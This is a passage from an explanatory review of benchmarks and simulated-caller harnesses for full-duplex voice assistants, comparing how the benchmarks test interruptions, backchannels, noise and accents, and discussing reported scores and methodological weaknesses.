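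However, using identical audio doesn't make published scores comparable. PersonaPlex's rate on the natural pauses is 34% in Kim's paper, 43% in NVIDIA's VoiceChat report, 66% in PersonaPlex's own paper and 72% in the JSALT run with VARF0. Moshi took the turn after every interruption in the 2025 tests, with a delay of 0.257 seconds, but after only 76.5% of interruptions in Kim's, with a delay of 1.229 seconds. Because the clips were the same, the differences must come from how each team ran or scored the model. JSALT advises comparing systems only at a stated voice and prompt.

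### Four kinds of overlap

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests how a system reacts to speech that starts while the system is talking. The researchers synthesised 200 interruptions, 99 backchannels, 100 remarks to another person and 100 pieces of background speech. The remarks to another person are in the caller's own voice, but 8 decibels quieter, slightly muffled and with two faint echoes, as if the caller had turned away. The background speech is in a different voice and 15 decibels quieter.

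GPT-4o then uses a transcript to classify what the system did next as responding to the overlapping speech, resuming what it was saying, expressing confusion, or something else, such as going silent. A system should respond to an interruption and resume after the other three sounds. The table gives the share of cases in which each system did so.

| | Freeze-Omni | Moshi | Gemini Live | Nova Sonic | GPT-4o Realtime |
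|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responded to an interruption | 72% | 50% | 33% | 24% | 78% |
| Resumed after a backchannel | 80% | 6% | 93% | 98% | 70% |
| Resumed after a remark to another person | 25% | 19% | 99% | 90% | 2% |
| Resumed after background speech | 25% | 7% | 30% | 98% | 4% |
| Time to stop for an interruption | 1.42 s | 1.16 s | 2.20 s | 2.25 s | 0.23 s |

The commercial versions were gemini-2.0-flash-live-001, Amazon's nova-sonic-v1:0 and OpenAI's gpt-4o-realtime-preview-2024-12-17, all of which have successors.

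Lin and colleagues identify two strategies. GPT-4o Realtime responds quickly to whatever it hears, while Nova Sonic and Gemini Live mostly keep talking. Nova Sonic ignored nearly all the background speech, but it also continued its earlier answer after 71% of real interruptions. GPT-4o Realtime stopped within a quarter of a second of an interruption, but it responded to 93% of the background speech, more often than to the interruptions.

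Gemini Live doesn't fit either strategy well. It never responded to a remark meant for another person, yet it responded to 70% of background speech and only 33% of interruptions. A system that could tell who was talking to it would respond to interruptions more often than to background speech. The cause may be something about the sound, such as the change of voice, but the test changes voice, loudness and topic together, so it can't separate their effects.

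The backchannel row also uses a more lenient rule than τ-Voice does. GPT-4o Realtime stopped speaking an average of 0.21 seconds after a backchannel began, which τ-Voice would count as an error. Here, stopping counts as a success if the system then resumes its sentence, which it did 70% of the time.

### Whole conversations from a script

*FD-Bench* (Peng, Chao and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single moments to whole conversations. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) warns against confusing it with Full-Duplex-Bench, which is unrelated. GPT-4o wrote 293 dialogues of up to five rounds between an assistant and a user in a hurry, with 1,196 interruptions in total. Peng and colleagues kept only the user's lines, synthesised them and separated them with silences of 6 to 10 seconds in the easy version, 4 to 6 in the medium one and 2 to 4 in the hard one.

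Peng and colleagues tested three open models: Moshi, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5. A model handles an interruption fully if it stops talking and then answers what the user said. They report the rates of stopping and answering separately, and multiplying the two gives the share of interruptions the model handled fully.

| Model | Stopped (easy) | Answered after stopping (easy) | Both (easy) | Both (hard) |
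|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 83.1% | 79.4% | 66% | 55% |
| VITA-1.5 | 75.7% | 54.7% | 41% | 36% |
| Freeze-Omni | 66.5% | 35.5% | 24% | 9% |

Each of the three models also started talking about two seconds before the user finished in 20 to 35% of the user's turns. Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 often took more than 10 seconds to stop for an interruption, which Peng and colleagues attribute to errors in voice activity detection and to unstable server software. Requests to repeat something were the most likely to make a model stop, but Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 answered them less often than any other kind of interruption. Noise played between the user's lines interrupted Moshi in 39 to 48% of cases, compared with about 6% for Freeze-Omni, which needs stronger evidence of speech before it reacts.

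Moshi replied to 62% of ordinary questions in the easy version but only 34% in the hard one, while its median delay in answering an interruption fell from 4.2 to 2.0 seconds. Peng and colleagues infer that frequent interruptions make Moshi respond faster. The fixed silences could also explain the shorter delay. If the user speaks again after three seconds, a reply that would have taken four never happens, so only the faster replies are measured. VITA-1.5's delays fell similarly, from 4.2 to 1.8 seconds, which makes this explanation more plausible.

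The script can also stop fitting the conversation, as in the restaurant example, which can distort the scores. Suppose GPT-4o wrote the user's next line, "Is the second one near the station?", for an assistant that suggests two hotels. If the system under test suggested only one, the sensible reply is to ask what the user means, but a scorer that rates relevance or helpfulness may mark it down. A system that invents a second hotel could score higher. The problem can grow with each round as the conversation moves further from the one the script was written for.

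### Interruptions that change the task

Two benchmarks from 2026 reduce this problem and test whether the system uses the information in the interruption. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a live conversation. A simulator writes each of the caller's lines from the conversation so far. It also writes an interruption, such as news that the budget has dropped, which has to make sense however the system phrases its answer. The harness synthesises both in advance and plays the interruption a fixed time after the system starts to answer.

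If a classifier judges that the system failed, the harness gives the earlier conversation to three other systems as text and replays the same exchange to them as audio. Human reviewers discard unrealistic cases, write a checklist for each of the rest and mark all four answers without knowing which system produced them. They sort most failures into three types:

- Contextual inertia: the system acknowledges the new information but doesn't apply it. In one example, it accepts that the caller avoids caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it.
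- Interruption amnesia: the system forgets an earlier instruction, for example to give every time in two time zones.
- Objective displacement: the system answers the interruption and abandons the original request.

| System | Passed (of 200) | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 |
| GPT-realtime (August 2025) | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 |
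| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 Flash native audio | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 |

These pass rates are probably lower than the systems would achieve in ordinary use, because a case was included only after one system appeared to fail it. This selection may also widen the gaps between systems, since a system that fails often contributes more of the cases and is likely to fail the ones it contributed.

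Modi and colleagues also gave all four systems the content of 48 conversations without the interruption. Failures fell from 92 to 55, a 40% drop that they attribute to the interruptions. Some of the drop could come from choosing conversations that had produced failures. Systems don't answer identically every time, so cases chosen this way will usually show fewer failures on a second attempt. Repeating the test with the interruptions left in would show how large this effect is. Even if removing the interruptions caused the whole drop, most of the failures don't depend on being interrupted.

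*IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the assistant's side. It has 45 scripted customer-service conversations with 428 interruptions, each of which cuts the assistant off partway through a sentence. The model under test receives the conversation up to that point, with the caller's lines as audio, and produces the next reply. The interruption therefore always fits the conversation, but the model has to continue one it didn't take part in. The model also never has to notice the interruption or stop talking, so IHBench doesn't measure timing.

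A language model compares each reply with one from GPT-4o Audio to decide which better advances the caller's task. It also checks each reply against a short list of requirements for that type of interruption. Across 27 model configurations, GPT Realtime 2 won the most comparisons (73%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on met all the requirements most often (70%, compared with 62% for GPT Realtime 2).

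Results varied widely with the type of interruption. Most models coped well when the caller added a detail or changed the subject. They did worse when an impatient caller wanted to skip ahead, with the OpenAI and Google models passing 48 to 69% of these cases. Backchannels such as "mm-hm" were the hardest for most models. After one, the assistant should continue from the exact word where it stopped. OpenAI's models did this in only 7 to 31% of cases, and otherwise tended to restart the sentence, comment on the "mm-hm" or say something new. The Gemini 2.5 models continued correctly in 62 to 68% of cases, but the newer Gemini 3 and 3.1 models did so in only 13 to 32%.

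A full-duplex system needs to be able to resume correctly after a backchannel such as "mm-hm" only if it stops talking when it hears one. gpt-realtime-1.5 stopped for 98% of backchannels in τ-Voice and continued correctly after only 13% of those in IHBench. A caller who says "mm-hm" to encourage it is therefore likely to make it stop and lose its place.

Salimi and colleagues compared 26 configurations with GPT-4o Audio, and all but two, GPT Realtime 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2, won less often as the conversation went on. The decline was steepest for open models. Open models also did about 8 percentage points worse on the comparisons when they heard the caller than when they read a transcript, while Gemini models did equally well with both.

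## Generating the simulated caller's words and voice

The harness in a live simulation has to produce the caller's words and voice and simulate the phone line's effect on the sound. In τ-Voice, Ray and colleagues use a language model to write each line and a speech synthesiser to read it out. The harness then adds noise and degrades the audio as a phone line would, before sending it to the system being tested. The settings at each step can change the system's score.

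### A private goal and a few facts

A τ-Voice scenario specifies the caller's reason for calling, what the caller knows and sometimes what the caller doesn't know. In the example call that includes the interruption "Jigsaw first", the caller plays Mei Patel, who wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. She knows her name and address but has forgotten her email address, so the system has to find her account by name and zip code. The prompt requires the language model to treat anything missing from the scenario as unknown. Otherwise the model might invent an order number, and the system would fail after searching for an order that doesn't exist.

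The prompt also instructs the caller to start with very little information and add details only when asked, so the system has to ask good questions. Mei Patel's scenario makes an exception for her opening line, which must mention both problems. That line lasts 17 seconds, and Google's model started talking over it twice. The length of the caller's turns can therefore affect timing scores too.

### What the caller will accept

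A caller's goal can still leave choices open. If an airline's agent offers an earlier flight for $180 more, a language model playing the passenger may accept in one run and refuse in the next. The two runs then leave different bookings in the database, and a scorer that accepts only one result will mark one run wrong, even if the agent behaved identically in both.

In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues prevent this with a decision tree, a set of rules that settles the caller's choices in advance. For example, a caller might accept an earlier flight if the price difference is under $200 and otherwise decline. The rules also specify which conditions the caller must insist on, which it can give up, and how it ranks seat types. The caller must decline any extra service the agent offers, because an unplanned upgrade would also change the database.

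Bogavelli and colleagues generated each goal together with its starting database and expected final state, so that the flights in the goal exist in the database. Human reviewers then checked that each goal had exactly one correct outcome. Three language models also attempted a text version of every scenario, and the benchmark includes only scenarios that at least one of them completed. A scenario that every voice system fails is therefore unlikely to be impossible.

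The drawback is that real passengers hesitate, change their minds and sometimes take the upgrade. The simulated caller can also break its own rules, so the harness checks each conversation before scoring it and reruns any that went wrong.

### Persona and wording

τ-Voice has seven personas. Two appear in the Clean condition, which has no added noise or interruptions, and five in the Realistic condition, which has both.

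| Persona | Condition | Accent | Other instructions for the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Delaney | Clean | American | Calm and clear |
| Lisa Brenner | Clean | American | Tense and impatient |
| Mildred Kaplan | Realistic | None specified | In her early 80s |
| Arjun Roy | Realistic | Bengali | Slow, distracted, sounds far away |
| Wei Lin | Realistic | Sichuan Mandarin | Fast, upbeat, distracted |
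| Mamadou Diallo | Realistic | French | Hurried, slightly annoyed |
| Priya Patil | Realistic | Maharashtrian | Hurried, slightly annoyed, faint room noise |

The harness sends these descriptions to the speech synthesiser. The language model, GPT-4.1, writes the words from a separate prompt, which in the Mei Patel example doesn't describe any of the seven personas. A persona therefore mainly changes how a line sounds. EVA-Bench also offers three personas (impatient, elderly and forgetful) that change both the wording and the voice.

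GPT-4.1 writes one line at a time, based on its prompt and the conversation so far. The prompt includes an instruction to use natural hesitations such as "um", but a later instruction is to be terse and avoid filler words. The model seems to have followed the later one, since Mei Patel doesn't say "um" or "uh" in the first two minutes of her call.

### Saying numbers and addresses aloud

If the language model wrote an email address in the usual way, the synthesiser would have to work out how to pronounce the symbols. τ-Voice therefore prompts the model to write "john underscore doe at gmail dot com", and to put commas between digits and between spelled letters ("J, O, H, N"). EVA-Bench has a similar rule, and its caller can also switch to the NATO alphabet ("bravo" for B) if the agent mishears something important.

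These details matter because most of the calls begin with an identity check. If the system gets one letter of a name wrong, it may not find the account, and then it can't do anything else the caller wants. Ray and colleagues found that this check was the main bottleneck in the failed calls they reviewed, even when the caller spelled everything out.

Spelling is also a hard test of timing because the short silences between letters can sound like the end of a turn. When Mei Patel had spelled her first name and reached the first letter of her surname, Google's model interrupted with "M E I, got it". She had to give the rest of her surname in her next turn.

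### Adding noise and a phone line

ElevenLabs v3, a commercial speech synthesiser, turns each line into sound at 24,000 samples per second. In the Realistic condition, the harness then applies these effects:

| Effect | Setting |
|---|---|
| Background noise (voices, television, street) | 15 dB quieter than the caller, drifting by up to 3 dB |
| Sudden noise (dog, siren, ringing phone) | About once a minute, from 10 dB quieter than the caller to 5 dB louder |
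| Muffling, as if the caller moved away from the phone | 20% of the caller's lines |
| Telephone coding | G.711 μ-law, 8,000 samples per second |
| Lost audio | About 2% on average, in bursts |

At 15 dB, the caller's voice has about 32 times the power of the background noise, so a person would hear the noise but could easily follow the words. The loudest sudden noises have about three times the power of the voice and could drown out a word.

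G.711 is a standard for coding phone calls. At 8,000 samples per second, it can carry only frequencies up to 4,000 Hz, which removes much of the difference between "s" and "f". Its μ-law version stores each sample in eight bits, with finer steps for quiet sounds than for loud ones. One passage of the τ-Voice paper describes the Clean condition as studio-quality audio, but the paper's settings apply telephone coding to that condition too, so comparing the two conditions can't show how much harm the coding does.

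The last effect imitates an internet call, which sends sound in small packets. A congested network tends to lose several packets close together. τ-Voice imitates this with the Gilbert-Elliott model, because dropping every packet with the same small probability would spread the losses too evenly. In this model, the line switches at random between a good state, in which no packets are lost, and a bad state, in which each packet has a 20% chance of being lost. The line has to be in the bad state a tenth of the time to lose 2% of packets overall (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02).

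Each loss removes 150 ms of audio, enough to delete the consonant that distinguishes "B" from "P". Mei Patel's three-minute call had 12 losses, totaling 1.8 seconds, or about 1% of the call. With so little audio lost, individual calls can be easier or harder than the average.

### Reading the system's words instead of hearing them

The simulated caller in τ-Voice reads a transcript of the system's speech and never hears the audio. The system's programming interface supplies the transcript along with the audio, and the harness passes the text to the caller, a method sometimes called transcript injection. This keeps the caller from mishearing a question and giving the wrong answer, which could make the system fail a task it had handled well.

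However, letting the simulated caller read a transcript also hides mistakes in the system's speech. Bogavelli and colleagues found that one synthesiser, Sonic 3, consistently pronounced the airport code LAX as "LEX". A human passenger might write down the wrong code, but a caller that reads the transcript would see "LAX" and carry on.

Ray and colleagues defend their choice by noting that annotators found the system's speech intelligible in all 91 calls they reviewed. Those calls were all failures on tasks that systems had mostly completed under easier conditions, not a random sample. A more serious weakness is that intelligible speech can still be wrong, as "LEX" is.

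EVA-Bench measures such errors by having an audio model check the names, codes and numbers that a system says. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, which is also in τ-Voice, once read out only nine digits of a ten-digit number, but it made mistakes in about 0.4% of the turns that contained such details. The worst cascade made them in 8.7% of its turns, although the check for cascades works somewhat differently. τ-Voice's published results cover only speech-to-speech models, so reading transcripts probably had little effect on them, but it would hide more errors if someone used the same harness to test cascades.

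In EVA-Bench, a speech recogniser called Scribe transcribes the agent's speech for the caller. The caller is prompted to expect recognition errors and to ask the agent to repeat anything that doesn't make sense. A mispronounced code can therefore disrupt the call, as it could with a person. The caller may also mishear correct speech, but this should be rare, since one of the benchmark's agents used the same recogniser and got nearly all of the caller's names and codes right.

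### A model trained to be the caller

General-purpose models are trained to be helpful assistants, which can make them poor callers. In *SpokenUS*, Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) report that speech models playing a customer tend to give all their details at once and sometimes start offering help instead of asking for it. Lee, Pyo and colleagues therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model specifically to play the caller.

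Lee and colleagues built a dataset of 52,390 dialogues with 1,034 hours of speech, most of it synthetic, and trained the model on 39,430 of the dialogues. They started from four collections of written dialogues in which people try to complete tasks such as making a booking. A language model added interruptions, hesitations and emotions, and split long numbers across several turns. It put most hesitations near names and numbers, because people stumble most there. A synthesiser then read the customers' lines in voices based on 542 real speakers. The recordings of real people came from another collection, SpokenWOZ.

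SpokenUS works in three modes. It listens until it decides to speak, then writes a script, then turns the script into sound. The script labels emotion and each hesitation, so a tester can compare what the caller was supposed to say with what it actually said.

Lee and colleagues tested SpokenUS on 100 goals from SpokenWOZ. It conveyed every required detail in 82% of conversations, about the same as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (80%), a general speech model more than twice its size. Listeners also rated its conversations as more natural overall than those of five general speech models (4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.18), but they heard only conversations in which the caller had conveyed every detail. In the other 18%, the system under test might fail the task because the caller left out a detail it needed. A harness built on SpokenUS would need to find and rerun those conversations, as EVA-Bench does with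 its own caller.

### What the added difficulty costs

Ray and colleagues measured how noise, accents and turn-taking behaviour affect performance on τ-Voice's 114 retail tasks. They tested models in the Clean condition, with each of the three added on its own, and with all three together. "Noise" includes muffling and lost audio, and "turn-taking" includes interruptions, backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

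| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise added | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents added | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Turn-taking added | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| Everything added | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores by 10 points on average, turn-taking by 7 and noise by 4. The effects varied widely between providers. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 points and Google's by only 1, while turn-taking lowered Google's by 11 and OpenAI's by 14.

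The smaller effects may be due to chance. Ray and colleagues ran the retail tasks twice, and OpenAI's Clean result averaged 67.5%. Since the table gives 71% for one run, the other must have been about 64%. That 7-point difference, with no change in conditions, is larger than the average effect of noise. Chance may also explain why xAI's model did better with everything added (39%) than with accents alone (30%). Ray and colleagues suggest that noise and turn-taking partly compensated for the accents, but it's hard to see how they would help. The overall drop from Clean to Realistic is better supported, because it was statistically significant for all three models across the two runs.

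Bogavelli and colleagues ran a similar test on 90 EVA-Bench scenarios, three times each. They gave the caller a French accent, added coffee-shop noise, or did both. The table shows the change in task completion in percentage points.

| System | French accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven cascades | −10.2 | −10.4 | −18.4 |
| Cascade with Scribe and Gemini 3 Flash | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
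| Cascade with Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 | −14.4 | −19.9 | −31.4 |
| Average of three speech-to-speech models | −0.2 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2 |

Cascades lost more on average, but their design may not be the cause. The two cascades with the most accurate speech recognisers, Scribe and Parakeet, lost no more than about 6 points in any condition. A cascade's language model depends on the recogniser's text, so it is unlikely to find an account if the recogniser gets the name wrong.

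Noise mainly affected the quality of the speech-to-speech models' conversations. The share that passed the experience measure, which combines timing, conciseness and progress, fell by 16 points.

### Accent or voice?

Bogavelli and colleagues object that τ-Voice changes the accent and the persona together. The persona descriptions support this, since adding "accents" replaces two American callers with five others, one of whom sounds far away and two of whom are in a hurry. If a system does worse, the cause could be the accent, the pace or the distance from the phone. Ray and colleagues themselves describe their accent results as indicative rather than definitive.

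Accents lowered gpt-realtime-1.5's score by 11 points in τ-Voice. In EVA-Bench, its score rose 4 points with the French accent, but that change wasn't statistically significant. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and accents differ. But an 11-point drop with τ-Voice's five personas doesn't mean that the model does worse with foreign accents in general.

EVA-Bench has a similar problem, which Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge. Their French accent comes with a different voice, because the synthesiser's library doesn't consistently offer the same voice in several accents. This change of voice may affect the experience scores. Noise lowered gpt-realtime-1.5's pass rate by 23 points with the original voices, but by about 15 points with the French ones. For GPT-Realtime-mini, the drop shrank from 14.3 points to 6.7. An accent is unlikely to make speech easier to follow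 in a noisy café, so the French voices may carry better over the noise. But for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live the drop grew from 11.5 points to 17.7, so chance could also explain the differences.

Using several voices for each accent, including several American ones, would help separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual voice. If scores differed as much between American voices as between accents, accent would probably not be the main cause of the differences.

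## Making the caller interrupt, acknowledge and hesitate

A simulated caller needs words, a voice and a way to decide when to speak. If it always waits for the system to finish, it can't test whether the system stops when interrupted or whether it keeps talking when the caller says "mm-hmm". Harness builders have tried three ways of timing the caller's speech.

In τ-Voice, a language model answers a yes-or-no question every two seconds. Dialpad, a business phone company, uses fixed rules that run whenever the system pauses. *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) describes these rules and checks how both callers behaved in practice. A third approach lets a speech model play the caller and choose its own timing, as in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* and in RUN, the live stage of OpenAI's guide.

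| Caller | What it receives | When it can cut in | What the tester can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | Transcript of the system's speech | Every 2 seconds while the system talks | Thresholds, interval between checks, prompts |
| Dialpad | Phone audio, which it transcribes | At each 200 ms pause in the system's speech | A number from 0 to 1 for each behaviour |
| *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* | Audio | Once the system has met the current goal (fast pace only) | Goals, fast or slow pace |
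| RUN | Audio | At any moment | Goal, persona, agenda, who speaks first |

### A question every two seconds

τ-Voice's simulated clock moves in ticks of 200 ms. While the system is talking, the harness consults a language model every ten ticks. The model reads the transcript so far, which breaks off in the middle of the system's current sentence, and answers two separate prompts.

One prompt is for deciding whether the caller should interrupt now. It lists points to consider, such as whether the caller has heard enough to have an answer or a correction ready, and discourages repeated interruptions after only a few words. The other is for deciding whether the caller should make a sound such as "mm-hmm". The answer should be yes only if the system has completed at least two full sentences without asking a question and the caller has been quiet for the last two or three exchanges. The prompt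 recommends silence in cases of doubt. If both answers are yes, the caller interrupts.

Fixed thresholds control the rest. The caller waits for one second of silence before answering. If the system talks over the caller, the caller stops after one second, but if the caller interrupted, it keeps talking for up to five. Testers can change all of these numbers. The simulated clock stops while the language model works, so a slow model doesn't make the caller late. The caller can still interrupt too late, because it can only decide to interrupt at each check. If the system reads out a wrong address just after a check, almost two seconds pass before the caller can object.

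In Mei Patel's call about the jigsaw, the caller interrupted eight times and made one backchannel. Seven of the interruptions answered a question the system was still asking or had just asked. For example, the system had reached "Which would you like to do fir" when the caller said "Jigsaw first." The prompt makes this likely, because the caller usually has an answer ready by the end of a question. People overlap like this too, but it is an easy test of yielding. In the transcript, the system finished the word "first" and its question ended there. Ray and colleagues recorded this as a yield, although the system would probably have stopped anyway. An interruption in the middle of a long explanation would be a better test.

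### Rules that run at every pause

Dialpad's caller receives only the sound on the phone line. It uses voice activity detection to find pauses and a speech recogniser to get the words. Whenever the system has been silent for 200 ms in the middle of its speech, the caller goes through these steps:

1. Interrupt if interruptions are on, the caller hasn't yet interrupted this turn, the system has said at least 12 words, those words aren't a question or a request, and the system has been talking for at least 10 − 8.5β seconds.
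2. Otherwise, make a backchannel if backchannels are on, this isn't the system's first turn, its words aren't a question or a request, and it has said enough. "Enough" is six words for the first backchannel in a turn, and another 25 − 17γ words for each one after that.
3. Otherwise, stay silent.

The tester sets β, which controls interruptions, and γ, which controls backchannels, to values between 0 (off) and 1. Raising β from 0.3 to 1 reduces the required talking time from 7.45 seconds to 1.5. Making the same change to γ reduces the spacing between backchannels from about 20 words to 8. The software recognises questions and requests by looking for a question mark or phrases such as "could you".

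A language model writes each interruption based on what the system has said so far, and a synthesiser reads it out. Backchannels are ready-made clips, so they play immediately. If the silence reaches 500 ms, a small language model decides whether the caller should answer or keep waiting.

The rules always give the same result for the same words and pauses, and they don't need a language model. However, they don't depend on whether the caller has a reason to interrupt, so the language model has to find one afterwards. They also rule out interrupting a question, which is what τ-Voice's caller mostly did in the Mei Patel call. If a system never paused for 200 ms while talking, the caller could never interrupt it, however high the setting.

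### How often the callers really cut in

Developers of test harnesses usually publish how they configured the caller, but not what it then did. Wang and colleagues therefore counted the caller's actions in 20 successful τ-Voice retail conversations. Their "2.0-second tick" for τ-Voice is the two-second check, not the 200 ms tick. They also ran their own caller in 20 conversations per setting with a commercial phone agent, changing one behaviour at a time. In the table, a "chance" is one check in τ-Voice and one 200 ms pause under the rules.

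| Caller and behaviour | Chances | Times it acted | Share of chances | Per system turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice, interruptions | 1,277 | 219 | 17.1% | 0.63 |
| τ-Voice, backchannels | 1,277 | 13 | 1.0% | 0.04 |
| Rules, interruptions, β = 0.3 | 244 | 36 | 14.8% | 0.24 |
| Rules, interruptions, β = 0.7 | 246 | 44 | 17.9% | 0.29 |
| Rules, interruptions, β = 1 | 194 | 57 | 29.4% | 0.54 |
| Rules, backchannels, γ = 0.3 | 188 | 78 | 41.5% | 0.55 |
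| Rules, backchannels, γ = 0.7 | 214 | 94 | 43.9% | 0.61 |
| Rules, backchannels, γ = 1 | 187 | 103 | 55.1% | 0.84 |

τ-Voice's conversations had 346 system turns, so its caller interrupted nearly two turns in three, or 11 times per conversation. Wang and colleagues call this a "highly aggressive persona" that rarely lets the agent finish a long turn. Ray and colleagues, on the other hand, describe their caller as more patient than real people. The audit doesn't separate an answer that overlaps the last word of a question from an interruption in the middle of an explanation. If most of the 219 interruptions were like those in the Mei Patel call, the caller was quick to answer more than it was aggressive.

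The language model approved only 16 backchannels, and three of those were overridden by an interruption at the same moment. The number is low largely because the prompt requires two full sentences from the system before a backchannel. The average system turn had fewer than four checks, so it lasted about seven seconds, which leaves little time after two sentences. The prompt also rules out backchannels when the system asks a question, as customer service agents often do.

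At 0.65 backchannels per conversation, τ-Voice's 278 tasks would produce about 180 for each system tested, which is plenty to distinguish OpenAI's backchannel score of 2% from xAI's 93%. But the 50 airline tasks would produce only about 33, too few to separate systems with similar scores.

With Dialpad's rules, interruptions and backchannels both became more frequent as their settings rose, but unevenly. Raising the interruption setting from 0.3 to 0.7 added only eight interruptions across 20 conversations. Wang and colleagues tested each setting for significance only against zero, where the rules can't act, so their tests don't show whether one setting produces more interruptions than the next. Even the lowest nonzero backchannel setting they tried produced a response at 41.5% of pauses, because the first backchannel in a turn needs only six words whatever the setting. A tester who wants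 only an occasional "mm-hmm" would have to rewrite that rule.

Raising β also makes interruptions come earlier. The share that came at the first pause in the system's turn rose from 14% at β = 0.3 to 56% at β = 1. If a system does worse at the higher setting, the cause could be the earlier timing or the larger number of interruptions.

### Adding "um" by prompt or by rule

Hesitation doesn't depend on what the other party is doing, so Wang and colleagues could study it without live calls. They took 299 points in earlier conversations at which the caller was about to speak, and had three language models write the caller's next line. The models got no instruction to hesitate, τ-Voice's instruction, or one of three others, which asked for hesitations occasionally, in roughly half of sentences, or in most sentences.

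Dialpad's rule instead edits a finished line before the synthesiser reads it. At each gap between words, it adds a hesitation with a probability of up to 20%, depending on a third setting, α. Half of the hesitations are "um" or "uh", 30% repeat the start of the next word, and the rest are pause markers. The rule skips email addresses and phone numbers to avoid making them harder to recognise. It also gives the same line the same hesitations every time, which makes a run easier to repeat.

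The table gives the number of "um"s and "uh"s per 1,000 words, followed by the share that came on the first word of a turn.

| Instruction | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 (0%) | 0 |
| Occasionally | 19.3 (67%) | 25.0 (18%) | 37.1 (53%) |
| Roughly half of sentences | 33.2 (65%) | 75.4 (28%) | 64.1 (57%) |
| Most sentences | 34.7 (63%) | 73.7 (38%) | 75.3 (60%) |
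| τ-Voice's prompt | 12.9 (72%) | 12.3 (36%) | 11.7 (61%) |

gpt-4o-mini and Gemini put more than half of their fillers on the first word, while gpt-5 spread them more widely. The position matters because a caller who says "um" and then speaks fluently gives the system little trouble. A hesitation in the middle of a sentence is more likely to sound like the end of a turn. With Dialpad's rule, only 11 to 16% of fillers came first, and the total rose steadily from 28.4 per 1,000 words at α = 0.25 to 83.8 at α = 1.

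Given the same instruction, one language model produced about twice as many fillers as another. Upgrading the model behind a caller may therefore change how the caller talks, even if the prompt stays the same.

τ-Voice's contradictory instructions about filler words looked like the reason its caller rarely hesitates. But when Wang and colleagues removed the line against fillers, the rate of hesitations rose by 22% for gpt-4o-mini and fell by 6% for the other two models. The contradiction therefore seems to matter less than the weakness of the original request. They didn't test GPT-4.1, the model that τ-Voice uses.

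The rule sometimes splits words that belong together, as in "Are you sure uh, about that?" Although the prompts asked for false starts, neither method produced longer restarts, in which the speaker abandons a phrase and begins again. Restarts would be a harder test than "um" because they can change what the caller is asking for.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their rules come closer to natural speech, but they didn't compare either method with recordings of people. They work for Dialpad and tested their own method on a single agent, whose rhythm they had used to tune the thresholds. They also didn't measure whether a different caller would change an agent's score. Their counts are good evidence that a caller's settings can be a poor guide to its behaviour, but much weaker evidence that rules make a better test.

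### A speech model as examiner

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* uses OpenAI's speech-to-speech model gpt-realtime as the caller, which it calls the examiner. The examiner hears the system's voice and works through a list of goals. In one restaurant scenario, it asks for a table tonight or tomorrow, gives the party size and asks for a window seat, then gives a name and number, and finally asks the system to confirm everything. It moves on only when the system has dealt with the current goal, and otherwise repeats or rephrases its request.

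The examiner has two paces. At the slow pace, it speaks only when the system has finished or paused for a long time. At the fast pace, it may also backchannel, or start on the next goal while the system is still talking.

The tester therefore controls the order of topics and the general pace, but not when the examiner interrupts. The published settings for both paces use voice activity detection to trigger replies and differ only in a switch called "interrupt_response". Judging by its name, the switch may control whether the examiner stops talking when it hears the system, which wouldn't by itself make the examiner interrupt. The benchmark doesn't report how often the fast examiner interrupted, so the size of the difference between the two paces is unknown.

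The scenarios come in four families:

- Daily: ordinary errands such as bookings, orders and troubleshooting.
- Correction: the examiner changes its mind, for example from a cold coffee to a hot one.
- Entity tracking: the examiner refers to the same thing in different ways, such as "the quieter one" and then "the one near the park".
- Safety: the examiner makes risky requests in 11 categories, including illegal activity, privacy and mental health.

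A Gemini 2.5 Flash model reads a timed transcript and scores turn-taking and instruction-following from 1 to 5 at each exchange. For every family except Daily, it also scores the whole conversation on the skill that family tests. The table shows these scores from the 2025 tests, with those for the fast examiner first and the slow examiner second.

| System | Correction | Entity tracking | Safety |
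|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.02 / 3.94 | 4.51 / 4.12 | 4.44 / 4.53 |
| Moshi | 2.88 / 3.46 | 2.76 / 3.84 | 3.67 / 3.51 |
| Freeze-Omni | 2.74 / 3.50 | 2.62 / 2.86 | 3.94 / 4.27 |

The slow examiner helped Moshi most with entity tracking and Freeze-Omni most with corrections. GPT-Realtime did slightly worse on both tasks with the slow examiner. The results have no error ranges, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

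On the Daily scenarios with the fast examiner, Moshi and GPT-Realtime scored almost the same for turn-taking (3.73 and 3.74), but Moshi scored much lower for following instructions (2.67 compared with 3.81). A test of turn-taking alone would not have shown this difference. All three systems got worse as conversations went on. Turn-taking declined gradually, while instruction-following tended to fall sharply and only partly recover.

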